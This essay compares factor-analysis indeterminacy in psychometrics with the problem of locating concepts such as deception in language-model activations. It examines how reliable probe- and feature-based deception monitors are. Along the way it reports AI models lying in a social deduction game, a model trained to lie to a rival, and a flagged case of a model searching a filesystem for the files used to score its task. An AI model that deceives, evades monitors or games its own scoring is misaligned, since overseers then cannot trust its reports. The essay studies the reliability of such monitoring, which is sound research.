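# Can human-labelled concepts be uniquely located in learned representations?

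## What it means to locate a concept

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained neural network computes internally. Many of its methods search for human concepts, such as honesty or awareness of being tested, in the numbers a network produces on its way to an answer. To locate a concept is to single out some part of those numbers and claim that it stands for the concept. Psychologists in psychometrics, the field that measures abilities and traits, have argued over the same kind of claim since the early twentieth century, when Charles Spearman explained the correlations among school test results by an unobserved general intelligence. Infinitely many sets of underlying abilities fit the same scores, and psychologists disagreed for decades over whether any one set was real.

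The problem matters in practice when someone has to judge whether an AI model is safe. Suppose an auditor watches a readout labelled "deception" while a model works through a task, and the readout stays low. The model may have been honest, or it may have deceived someone while the readout tracked something else, detected only one kind of deception, or responded too weakly to set off an alarm.

Developers already use such readouts. Anthropic described one example in its 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers listed concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of evaluation, and found internal features that corresponded to them. They sampled transcripts during training and flagged those on which a feature peaked in the 99th percentile of a reference set. After some automatic sorting, people read the most worrying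 groups. In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a filesystem for the files used to score its task. People check what the model did after a high reading but not after a low one, so the value of a low reading depends entirely on how reliably the feature responds to the behaviour.

Labels for learned features vary a good deal in reliability. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put 38 language models into a social deduction game at a point where lying about a hidden role was the easiest way to win. Every model lied at least once. Most of the features they examined, which an automatic procedure had labelled with phrases such as "deception and betrayal", were inactive during the lies. Only one, concerning secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. Turning deception-labelled features up or down in another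 model did not stop it lying. The samples were small (2 to 30 trials per model), and either bad labels or a form of deception that no single feature captures could explain the result.

An accurate detector can also miss many cases. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, reports a detector for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, the detector caught 56.8 percent of the runs that contained falsification. At 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent, so a low score was weak evidence of honesty even though the signal was clearly present.

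### Activations and the tools for reading them

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers for the input text, called its activations or its representation. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A concept direction is a direction in that space that a researcher takes to stand for a named concept. Using directions this way relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all are.

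A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a human label. To probe for honesty, a researcher would collect honest and dishonest answers, record the activations h for each, and fit a list of weights w so that the weighted sum wᵀh is high for one class and low for the other. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this work flourished mainly in 2016–2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer.

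A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. They commonly compute it by averaging the activations over prompts that show the concept and subtracting the average over prompts that do not.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that maps the activations to a longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and a decoder that maps the list back. Training uses no concept labels. People or a language model label the features afterwards, based on the inputs that activate them most strongly.

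*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows why a probe and a steering vector for the same concept should not be treated as one direction, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. If a change of units makes one coordinate of the activations ten times larger, the steering vector must grow tenfold in that coordinate to have the same effect, while the probe's weight must shrink tenfold to give the same output. Matching the two therefore requires first assuming that lengths or angles in the activation space are meaningful.

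### The factor model

Psychologists explain correlations among test scores with the factor model:

x = Λξ + ε

Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, gives the standard reading of each term. The list x holds one person's scores on p tests, rescaled so that each test has mean 0 and variance 1. The list ξ (xi) holds that person's values on m factors, where m is smaller than p. A factor is an unobserved variable that the psychologist posits to explain why several tests correlate. Λ (capital lambda) is a table with a row for each test and a column for each factor, and each entry, called a loading, is the weight of that factor in that test. The list ε (epsilon) holds the part of each score that is specific to that test, including measurement error, and is uncorrelated with the factors.

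Only x is observable. From the scores of many people a psychologist can compute how the tests correlate, and the model implies that the table of correlations equals

ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

where Φ (phi) holds the correlations among the factors and Ψ (psi) the variances of the test-specific parts. If the factors are uncorrelated, Φ drops out, and the correlation between two tests is simple arithmetic: multiply their loadings on each factor and add up the products. Two different sets of loadings that give the same table fit the correlations equally well.

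Suppose four tests measure vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and algebra. Scores on the two verbal tests correlate at .68, as do scores on the two numerical tests, and each verbal test correlates with each numerical test at .32. The loadings below all reproduce these correlations.

| Test | Verbal (uncorrelated) | Numerical (uncorrelated) | General | Contrast | Verbal (correlated) | Numerical (correlated) |
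|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | .8 | .2 | .707 | +.424 | .825 | 0 |
| Reading | .8 | .2 | .707 | +.424 | .825 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | .2 | .8 | .707 | −.424 | 0 | .825 |
| Algebra | .2 | .8 | .707 | −.424 | 0 | .825 |

If the two abilities are uncorrelated, vocabulary and reading should correlate at (.8 × .8) + (.2 × .2) = .68, and vocabulary and arithmetic at (.8 × .2) + (.2 × .8) = .32. Both predictions are correct. A psychologist who stopped here might conclude that people have two independent talents, and that every test draws mainly on one and slightly on the other.

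If both axes are turned by 45 degrees, each new loading is the sum or difference of the old ones divided by √2. Every test then loads (.8 + .2)/√2 = .707 on one axis and (.8 − .2)/√2 = .424 on the other, with a minus sign for the numerical tests. The correlations are .5 + .18 = .68 within pairs and .5 − .18 = .32 across them. These loadings suggest a different picture of the mind, in which one general ability raises all four scores and a second factor reflects whether a person leans towards words or numbers.

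The axes need not stay at right angles. Let the new verbal factor be .8 of the old verbal factor plus .2 of the old numerical one, and the new numerical factor be .2 of the old verbal factor plus .8 of the old numerical one, both rescaled to variance 1. Each test now loads .825 on its own factor and 0 on the other, and the factors correlate at .32/.68 = .47. The model implies a correlation of .825 × .825 = .68 between tests in the same pair and .825 × .47 × .825 = .32 between tests in different pairs. A reader could now easily conclude that there are two distinct abilities, each with its own pure tests, and that something unknown makes people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Some psychologists would then posit a general factor to explain the .47 correlation.

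The descriptions also predict the same scores for each individual. Suppose a pupil is one standard deviation above average on the uncorrelated verbal factor and exactly average on the numerical one. Her expected scores are .8 on the verbal tests and .2 on the numerical tests. On the rotated axes she is .707 above average in general ability and .707 towards words, and on the correlated axes she is .97 above average verbally and .24 above average numerically. Her expected scores are the same in both cases. We therefore cannot tell from the tests whether she is average with numbers or slightly better than average. Testing another ten thousand pupils would not help, because a larger sample only makes the figures .68 and .32 more precise.

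The correlations alone do not determine the axes, so the model needs added restrictions. According to Peeters, m factors require at least m² − m of them, which is two in this case. Fixing the correlation between the factors at zero supplies one. Requiring vocabulary to load zero on one factor and arithmetic to load zero on the other supplies both, and yields the correlated abilities. Louis Thurstone's criterion of simple structure, under which each test should load on few factors, would favour the same axes.

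### The same algebra for activations

An activation vector can take the place of the test scores. Write it as a combination of directions:

h = Az = (AR)(Rᵀz)

The activations for a given input are Az, where the columns of A are directions in activation space and z holds the amount of each direction. For any rotation matrix R, RRᵀ is the identity, so Az = (AR)(Rᵀz). The columns of AR are therefore a new set of directions that, with the new amounts Rᵀz, give the same activations. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, use this step to show that infinitely many loading matrices A have the same likelihood when the factors z are independent and normally distributed. They also treat a learned representation as the counterpart of a set of factors.

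Suppose one column of A stood for "this statement is false" and another for "the speaker means to mislead". Rotating them by 45 degrees gives one direction that runs from honest truth to outright lie and another from honest mistake to misleading truth. Someone could give either pair sensible names. Two auditors, one monitoring "outright lie" and the other "means to mislead", would be looking at the same plane of activation space but could disagree about a particular answer.

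Yao and colleagues state the more general version, in which any invertible matrix B can replace the rotation, with B⁻¹ undoing its effect on the amounts. They add that a penalty on non-zero amounts, like those used to train SAEs, leaves only the freedom to reorder the directions and flip their signs. The algebra therefore does not settle whether a network has natural axes, but it shows that identifying them from a list of activations requires a further assumption, such as sparsity, or evidence about how the network's own operations act on different axes.

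Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. Often they fix it only in part, and the quantity is then called identifiable "up to" the changes that remain undetectable. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a model as identifiable up to some equivalence relation if any two parameter settings that yield the same data distribution are equivalent under that relation. Claims about concepts in networks vary in strength.

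- A single direction: every solution that meets the assumptions gives the same line for the concept, and only the length of the vector is a matter of convention.
- Directions up to order and sign: the data fix the set of lines, but neither their numbering nor which end of each is positive. In the test example, this freedom would allow the contrast factor to favour numbers instead of words. A slightly weaker version leaves the units open as well. Names have to come from elsewhere.
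- Any invertible linear mixture: each coordinate may become a weighted sum of all the others, provided that one fixed matrix can reverse the change. The correlated abilities are such a mixture of the uncorrelated ones. Whatever a linear probe could predict before the change, it can still predict afterwards, but no axis stands out.
- The subspace only: the data fix the plane, or larger set of directions, within which a concept varies, and supply no coordinates inside it. Yao and colleagues cite the days of the week and the months, which some language models represent as circles, so that the computation needs two dimensions and no single direction is enough.

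Knowing a table of loadings A up to an invertible mixture B is equivalent to knowing the subspace it spans, because A and AB span the same space. The two differ for the amounts z, since a mixture preserves the amounts in scrambled form, whereas a subspace alone provides no scale for measuring them.

The grades matter because strong agreement at one grade can be mistaken for agreement at a higher one. Marconato and colleagues cite an earlier theorem about pairs of language models that have equal dimension and give identical probabilities for every next word. If their representations span the whole space, each model's representations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. A concept's direction in one model then has a counterpart in the other, but it need not be an axis in either. Mueller and colleagues measured the grade directly, using sentences they had generated with known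 voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. The SAEs they tested recovered the concepts up to a linear transformation, but not up to order and sign. Although most features responded to only one concept, each concept was spread over many features, and a probe's accuracy generally levelled off at about ten features.

### Present, along one direction, and in use

When researchers say they have located a concept, they may mean that the activations contain information about it, that this information lies along one direction, or that the model uses that direction. These claims need different evidence.

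A probe's success on new examples is good evidence that a representation contains a concept, but its failure is much weaker evidence that the concept is absent. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, a prompt containing a secret bit (0 or 1) to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded the model until it lied to the rival every time, then trained a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, an almost perfect ranking in reverse order. Yet a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe could have learned to track either the true bit or the answer the game prescribed, because the two were always identical in conversations with allies. The second probe did have about twice as many examples,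 and the bit appeared in the prompt, so the experiment concerns a retained fact more than a belief. It still shows that a probe can fail when the information is present.

The claim that a concept has a single direction is stronger. A probe always returns one direction, whatever the concept's structure, and many directions may separate the same examples. Deception may be too varied for a single direction to capture. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a universal deception probe improved AUROC by 0.032, compared with 0.108 when they matched probes to particular types of deception. They chose the matches with hindsight, so the larger figure is an upper limit, though tests on synthetic data suggested that an auditor who knew the type in advance could reach it. If different kinds of deception have different directions, a low reading on one direction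 is weak evidence about the others.

Whether a concept is used is a causal question, and the four tests show how use differs from presence. On the correlated axes, vocabulary has a loading of zero on the numerical factor, so numerical ability plays no part in producing the vocabulary score. But the two correlate at .825 × .47 = .39, so a psychologist could predict one from the other with some success. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) makes the same distinction for networks. It calls a direction causally inert when its causal effect is close to zero, and a probe intervention-faithful to the extent that shifting the value it reads changes the output as the true relationship predicts.

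Experiments have found that the parts of a representation from which a probe can decode a concept are not always the parts that affect the model's output, and vice versa. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation that belonged to the objects flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from those parts, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked one set of SAE features twice, by how heavily a probe weighted them and by how strongly they affected a model's choice between "True" and "False". Many of the features the probe weighted heavily had little effect on the choice. A smaller group ranked high on both measures, which makes those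 features better candidates for a concept the model uses.

A feature that affects behaviour may affect more than the concept it is named for. When Mueller and colleagues steered the feature that best matched one concept, that concept shifted as expected, but so did several unrelated ones, even though correlational scores had suggested clean separation.

Psychologists usually extract factors from the correlations between test scores, rotate them, and check which tests load heavily on each before proposing a name such as "verbal ability". They risk giving a persuasive name to an arbitrary axis. Interpretability researchers mostly work in the opposite order. With a probe, they start from a name and labelled examples and look for a matching direction. That direction may separate the examples for some reason other than the concept, or the network may not represent the concept as a single unit.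 SAEs are closer to factor analysis, because training produces the features and researchers label them afterwards. Anthropic's monitoring combined the approaches by matching features learned without labels to a list of concepts written in advance.

The fields also differ in what researchers can observe and change. A psychologist would have to recover m factors and p test-specific parts from only p scores. That is too many unknowns, so different factor scores for the same people satisfy the model even when the loadings are fixed. The psychologist also cannot raise a pupil's numerical ability by one unit, keep everything else about her mind the same, and have her retake the algebra test. A researcher studying activations can record every number in h, compute a probe's output exactly, and run the same input again with one direction altered.

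## The case that simple structure reveals real factors

Realists about factors believe that some of the axes psychologists recover from test scores correspond to separate abilities that people have whether or not anyone tests for them. Spearman proposed the simplest version in 1904, in which a person's score on any test depends partly on a single factor, general intelligence (g), and partly on a factor specific to that test.

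Psychologists can check the theory against the correlations among any four tests. If test i loads aᵢ on g and the tests share nothing else, then tests i and j correlate at aᵢaⱼ. The products r₁₂r₃₄ and r₁₃r₂₄ then both equal a₁a₂a₃a₄, so the difference between them, known as a tetrad difference, is zero. For vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and algebra, the first product is .68 × .68 = .46 and the second is .32 × .32 = .10, so one factor cannot account for the correlations among these tests.

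Most sets of tests (psychologists call them batteries) fail in the same way. Thurstone's *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931) described this as a serious limitation of Spearman's technique, which could not deal directly with group factors (factors that enter some of the tests but not all). In *The Vectors of Mind*, his 1934 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Thurstone also questioned how Spearman identified g. He accepted that intelligence tests have something in common, since they all correlate positively. But a psychologist could assemble several batteries whose tetrad differences all vanished, each with its own common factor, and then find that a mixture of tests from all of them needed more than one factor. It would then be unclear which of the common factors was g. Spearman used perceptual tests as the reference, a choice Thurstone called "statistically arbitrary"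 because verbal or arithmetical ability would have served equally well.

Thurstone gave an example from twenty tests that William Brown had used to support Spearman's theory of a general factor, g. Two factors accounted for the correlations, and the tests fell into a verbal cluster and a perceptual one. Brown had identified the perceptual cluster with g and attributed the remainder to verbal ability. Thurstone thought it just as logical to call the verbal cluster general and treat perception as the special talent.

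Thurstone's own proposal began from geometry. He represented each test as an arrow, with a small angle between two arrows when the tests correlated highly. Turning the axes changes every loading but does not move the arrows, so the clusters and the angles between them stay the same. In data from W. P. Alexander, five verbal tests formed one cluster and four performance tests another. The angle between the clusters was less than 90 degrees, so the two abilities were correlated. In 1934 Thurstone still regarded the location of the axes as arbitrary and looked to the clusters for something more permanent. Simple structure was his later attempt to find permanent axes as well.

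### The criteria

Thurstone's 1935 book, which has the same title as the address, contains three criteria for a table of loadings on r factors. Suzuki, in *因子分析の単純構造(長文)*, a Japanese discussion of simple structure, quotes them from the first edition:

1. Each test has at least one loading of zero.
2. Each factor has at least r tests that load zero on it.
3. For every pair of factors, at least r tests load zero on one but not on the other.

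By 1947 Thurstone had five criteria for simple structure. The ones he added apply to pairs of factors. Few tests should load on both factors, and when there are four or more factors in total, many tests should load on neither.

The number r in the second criterion matters because, with r factors, a psychologist can always tilt the axes until r − 1 chosen tests load zero on a factor. One more zero is not guaranteed, because another test has to line up with those already chosen. In the four-test example r is 2, so anyone can make arithmetic load zero on the verbal factor. Algebra then loads zero too, which was not guaranteed. The correlated verbal and numerical axes meet all three criteria, whereas the uncorrelated pair and the general and contrast axes produce no zeros.

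The realist's most persuasive argument is that zeros also have a causal interpretation. If verbal ability plays no part in solving a maze, a maze test should load zero on the real verbal factor, whatever other tests a psychologist gives. If the mind has many abilities and each task uses only a few, the true axes will produce many zeros, while axes at other angles will mostly produce mixtures. So when one position of the axes gives far more zeros than chance would, the realist infers that those axes match the abilities that produced the scores.

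The inference needs evidence that not all data would yield an equally good position. Cattell and Gorsuch tested this by comparing data with a natural structure, from a problem about balls, with two artificial and relatively random tables. They searched from several starting points for the position with the most near-zero loadings. The structured data had more near-zero loadings at the best position, and the searches returned to that position more exactly. This is fair evidence that simple structure can detect order in data, though a well-defined position could still be the wrong one.

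Thurstone let the axes depart from right angles because he saw no reason why real abilities should be uncorrelated in a particular group of people. Height and weight are different attributes even though they correlate, and how strongly they correlate depends on who is measured. In *Second-Order Factors* (1944), he argued that selecting people by their test results would similarly change the correlations between factors but not the factors themselves.

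He also expected these axes to stay the same when the battery changed, unlike a general factor drawn through the middle of the tests. In the four-test battery, the axis that accounts for the most shared variance lies midway between the verbal and numerical pairs, and every test loads .71 on it. If we add four more tests exactly like vocabulary, this axis moves towards the verbal tests, so that vocabulary loads .81 and arithmetic .50, even though nothing about the pupils has changed. On the correlated axes, vocabulary still loads .825 on the verbal factor and 0 on the numerical one.

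### Turning the criteria into a formula

Early factor analysts plotted the tests and turned the axes by hand, so two careful people could reach different results. Henry Kaiser's varimax (1958) replaced their judgement with a quantity to maximise:

V = Σₖ [ (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ² )² ]

Here p is the number of tests and λⱼₖ is the loading of test j on factor k. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on one factor, which is large when some tests load heavily on the factor and others hardly at all. The procedure rotates the axes, keeping them at right angles, to maximize the sum of these variances over all factors.

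For the four tests, V is .18 on the uncorrelated verbal and numerical axes and 0 on the general and contrast axes. No other pair of perpendicular axes has a higher V than .18, so varimax selects the uncorrelated verbal and numerical pair. It cannot select the correlated axes, which have the zeros Thurstone wanted, because it keeps the axes at right angles.

Newer criteria allow correlated factors. In *Rotation to Sparse Loadings Using Lp Losses and Related Inference Problems*, Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2025) choose the rotation that minimises the sum of the loadings' absolute values, each raised to a power no greater than 1. With the power set at 1, the total is 4.5 for the general and contrast axes, 4.0 for the uncorrelated pair and 3.3 for the correlated pair, so this criterion agrees with Thurstone's. Liu and colleagues also proved that when the true table is sparse, meaning that most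 of its loadings are zero or close to it, the rotated loadings converge on the true ones as the sample grows, under stated conditions. Realists have independent reasons to expect sparsity, which a formula designed to find sparse loadings cannot provide.

In *Factor Analysis*, written much later, Ertel rejects the expectation altogether. He considers simple structure a mistake from the beginning and proposes varimin, which minimises the quantity that varimax maximises. On the four tests, varimin would give the general and contrast axes.

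### Boxes

Thurstone could not observe the mind directly to check whether his axes were right, so he tested the method on objects whose dimensions he knew. In the best-known version, he took 20 boxes and computed 20 measurements for each from its length x, width y and height z, including x², log x, x² + y² and x² + y² + z². He then analysed the correlations as if he did not know how the measurements had been computed. He found three factors, none of which matched a dimension of the boxes until he rotated them to simple structure. They were then recognisably length, width and height.

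The three factors correlated because large boxes tend to be large in every direction. The result was impressive partly because many of the measurements violated the factor model's assumption that each measurement is a sum of contributions from the factors. Squares and logarithms, for example, are not sums of length, width and height.

Other researchers tried the same exercise with bottles, cups of coffee and balls; J. Scott Armstrong cites Overall (1964) for a bibliography of these studies. Armstrong designed his own version to go wrong. In *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong, 1967), an imaginary analyst named Tom Swift receives 63 solid metal boxes and has to find a short way of describing them. His staff take 11 measurements, all of which depend on five quantities: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Following common practice, Swift extracts principal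 components (weighted sums of the measurements that capture as much variance as possible), keeps those that account for more variance than a single measurement would, and rotates them while keeping them at right angles.

The analysis produces three factors, and every measurement loads above .70 on exactly one of them. The factors account for 90.7 percent of the variance, and Swift names them compactness, intensity and shortness. When he keeps four factors, he gets thickness, length and width, but density and cost remain together in "intensity". When he adds nine more properties of the metals, such as hardness and melting point, he gets five factors, which he names impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length. Armstrong objected that someone with no prior theory could not tell which of these results to believe.

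Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, replied that Swift had used the wrong methods. Principal components do not separate the variance that measurements share from the variance unique to each. Right-angled axes were also a poor choice, because under Armstrong's rules no box could be thicker than it was wide or wider than it was long. When Preacher and MacCallum simulated 10,000 boxes under the same rules, thickness and width correlated at .60.

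They then repeated the analysis on a reconstruction of the data, using a proper factor model and correlated axes. Two standard checks both indicated four factors. Thickness, width and length each loaded above 1 on its own factor, which is possible when factors correlate. Each loaded no more than .12 in size on the factors for the other two dimensions. But density and cost per pound still shared the fourth factor, with loadings of 1.00 and .75.

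The repair preserves Thurstone's result for the dimensions of a box and shows that much of Armstrong's trouble came from his procedure, but it does not fully answer his complaint. Preacher and MacCallum attribute the merging of density and cost into one factor to a shortage of measurements. Cost had only one direct measure, and a factor model needs at least two to separate a common factor from something specific to a single test. Armstrong's choice of metals probably contributed too. Gold was both the densest and the most expensive of the nine, so density and price would have tended to rise together. An analyst who did not already know about density and price would have found a clean, strong factor with no indication that it combined the two.

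### The choice of tests

Thurstone's box measurements included functions of length alone, width alone and height alone, which could mark out the three axes. Reyburn and Taylor argued more generally that simple structure recovers, at best, the factors that the investigator put in. They thought an investigator could make any set of factors satisfy the criteria by choosing suitable tests.

In the verbal and numerical example, we could replace the four tests with two sets of word problems and two questionnaires on whether a pupil would rather write an essay or solve equations. The word problems load .5 on each of the uncorrelated abilities, and the questionnaires load .5 on the verbal factor and −.5 on the numerical one. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the word problems load .71 on the general factor and 0 on the contrast, while the questionnaires load 0 on the general factor and .71 on the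 contrast. The turned axes satisfy all three of Thurstone's criteria for this battery, even though the original four tests ruled them out.

A realist can reply that this battery is strange and that a sensible psychologist would include purer tests of each ability. But deciding which tests are pure requires some prior idea of what the abilities are. Carroll found a related dependence on test purity when he devised an early formula for rotation and reanalysed the box problem. His criterion came closer to simple structure when fewer tests drew on several factors at once, and when many did, an investigator might want to correct the result by hand. Reyburn and Taylor accepted that theory had to come first. They proposed passing the first axis through a cluster of tests hypothesised to share a factor, then placing the remaining axes the same way.

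Realists answer that no one should trust a factor from a single study. Thurstone distinguished invariant factors, which reappear with new people and new tests, from incidental ones, which are genuine but specific to one occasion. If an especially skilled examiner gave some of the tests to some of the pupils, those tests might share a factor unrelated to their content. In one study, all the tests shown by projector formed a factor, and no one could say whether it reflected a mental function or the pupils' motivation. Thurstone's remedy was to construct new tests, predict how they would load, and give them to differently selected groups. A researcher who had merely built a factor into the original tests could easily get these predictions wrong.

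A later encyclopedia entry, *Factor Analysis* (2004), uses the same idea to distinguish sharply between components and common factors. Components are weighted sums of the observed variables, so they change when the variables change and have no independent existence. Common factors can correspond to something that exists apart from any set of observed variables, but the model does not establish that they do in a particular case.

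To compare factors from two studies, psychologists usually compute a congruence coefficient, which Cyril Burt introduced in 1948 and Ledyard Tucker popularised. If xⱼ and yⱼ are the loadings of test j on the factors being compared, the coefficient is

c = Σⱼ xⱼyⱼ / √( Σⱼ xⱼ² · Σⱼ yⱼ² )

Tucker's congruence coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. By the usual convention, a value between .85 and .94 indicates fair similarity between two factors, and researchers treat the factors as equal at .95 or above.

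These thresholds are lenient for this question. In the four-test example, the uncorrelated verbal factor has loadings of .8, .8, .2 and .2, and the correlated one has loadings of .825, .825, 0 and 0. Their congruence is .97, so by convention they are the same factor, even though verbal ability contributes to arithmetic only in the uncorrelated solution. The general factor and the uncorrelated verbal factor have a congruence of .86, which counts as fair similarity. The coefficient does not subtract the average loading, so positive loadings raise it even when the patterns differ. The uncorrelated verbal and numerical factors have opposite patterns, but their congruence is still .47.

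High congruence between samples is also weaker evidence than it seems when both samples took the same tests. Any fixed rule for placing the axes, including one that draws a general factor through the middle, will give similar loadings when the correlations are similar. Thurstone's claim can be tested directly only by changing the test battery, and the evidence from such changes was less settled. Reyburn and Taylor charged that simple structure had failed to keep either the loadings or individuals' scores constant when the tests changed. *An Empirical Study of the Factor Analysis Stability Hypothesis* (Bechtoldt, 1961) examined the invariance claim through eight analyses of two data sets, but had to estimate the effect of some technical choices empirically because no sampling theory for them was available.

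### The general factor returns

Once Thurstone had allowed the primary factors to correlate, he could analyse their correlations too. A single factor that accounts for these correlations is a second-order general factor. In the four-test example, verbal and numerical ability correlate at .47. A general factor on which each loads √.47 = .69 explains this exactly, but so would other pairs of loadings with the same product. Thurstone noted that one factor can nearly always fit even three primaries, so a serious check needs at least four primaries.

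In 1957 John Schmid and John Leiman published what became the standard way of expressing such a hierarchy as uncorrelated factors. The principle was already in Thurstone's 1944 paper. It divides each primary factor into a part it shares with the general factor and a remainder, called a group factor, that is uncorrelated with everything else. The calculation for the four tests is short:

- Each test's loading on the general factor is .825 × .69 = .57.
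- Its loading on its own group factor is .825 × √(1 − .47) = .60.
- Tests in the same pair correlate at .57² + .60² = .68, and tests in different pairs at .57² = .32.

This version brings back Spearman's g alongside a verbal and a numerical group factor, giving the four tests three factors instead of two primary ones. The correlations between the tests are unchanged, so the new set contains no extra information about them.

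Thurstone thought that a second-order factor might be more fundamental than a general factor extracted directly from the tests, since it would take part in the primary abilities, and he hoped it would help reconcile his theory with Spearman's. He also showed that the choice of cases could easily produce such a factor. He constructed 32 trapezoids from four lengths, took 16 measurements of each, and recovered the four lengths as correlated factors. They were correlated because he had deliberately avoided combining very large lengths with very small ones. A second-order factor of size, with loadings of .71, .70, .73 and .45, accounted for the correlations. He expected this factor to disappear if the lengths were assigned at random.

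A follower of Spearman could therefore say that g was present beneath the primary abilities, while a follower of Thurstone could say that it merely summarised how those abilities happened to go together in one group of people. Rotating the tests to simple structure could not decide between them, because both accepted the same primaries and the same correlations. Thurstone suggested testing whether one factor still accounted for the correlations among the primaries in groups selected in quite different ways. If it did, psychologists should look for a cause, but they would still have to find out whether that cause was a single ability.

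## The case that factors are summaries mistaken for things

A general factor can keep reappearing in test scores even if nobody has a general ability. The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson had realised this by 1914 (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009, *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*), and he proposed a model to demonstrate it. In his model, the mind contains many small, independent elements called bonds. Each test draws on some of these bonds, and two tests correlate because they have some bonds in common.

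A very small case shows the effect. Suppose there are six bonds, which vary independently from person to person and each have variance 1. Each of four tests adds up three of them:

| Test | Bonds it uses |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 |
| C | 2, 4, 6 |
| D | 3, 5, 6 |

Every pair of tests shares exactly one bond, so every correlation is 1/3. Each product of two correlations is therefore 1/9, so all the tetrad differences are zero, as Spearman's check requires. A psychologist would find a single general factor with a loading of √(1/3) = .58 on every test, and no sign of any other factor. Yet no bond enters more than two of the tests, so nothing in these minds contributes to all four.

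In the full model, the pool of bonds is large and each test samples it at random. If test i uses a proportion qᵢ of N bonds and test j uses a proportion qⱼ, they share about Nqᵢqⱼ of them. Their correlation is then

Nqᵢqⱼ / √(Nqᵢ · Nqⱼ) = √qᵢ · √qⱼ

This has the same form as Spearman's aᵢaⱼ, so one factor fits, and each test's loading is the square root of the proportion of bonds it uses. A test that draws on 64 percent of the bonds loads .8 on the general factor, and one that draws on 25 percent loads .5. On this account, a high loading shows that a test draws on a large share of the bonds, whereas Spearman would have said that the test measures g well.

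Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson's bonds model only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and that Thomson disavowed it as an accurate description of how the mind physically works. The first objection is partly right, because the sum of a person's N bonds correlates √qᵢ with test i, just as g should, and among people with the same sum the tests no longer correlate. Someone could reasonably call that sum g, but its parts are independent and no single process has to correspond to it. Thomson's disavowal matters less, because his model can be a counterexample to the claim that correlations prove a common cause even if nobody believes it describes the brain. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), who worked out how to fit the bonds model in *Measuring mental capacity*, concluded that it is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although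 the two give radically different pictures of how the brain works.

Other evidence counts against the bonds model as a theory of the brain. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, both defenders of g, pointed out that some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor. Tasks that seem unrelated, such as scanning a display and scanning memory, correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes causes one very specific impairment, but the model predicts a general decline. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) cites these problems as the reason the theory never gained much acceptance, and adds that Jensen used similar arguments when he discussed whether g is a single process.

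### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed another mechanism, mutualism, which does not need shared parts. In their model, cognitive processes start out undeveloped and uncorrelated, and help each other grow. Better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient.

They compare the mind to a set of lakes. An ecologist who measured water quality and the number and diversity of plants and animals might find that lakes which do well on one measure tend to do well on the others. A factor analysis would then produce a general factor of lake quality. The ecologist would not have to look for one hidden property behind it, because the organisms in a lake affect each other and the water. (Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that real lakes also contain a lot of competition, which would spoil the simple pattern.)

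Their equation for the growth of process i comes from mathematical models of animal populations:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of the process and aᵢ controls how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the level it would reach by itself, which depends on biological constraints such as the size of the relevant neural system. Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help that process i gets from process j, and the sum covers all the other processes. The first term alone gives growth that speeds up and then levels off at Kᵢ. With the second term, growth stops when

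xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each process ends up at its own limit plus whatever help it gets from the others.

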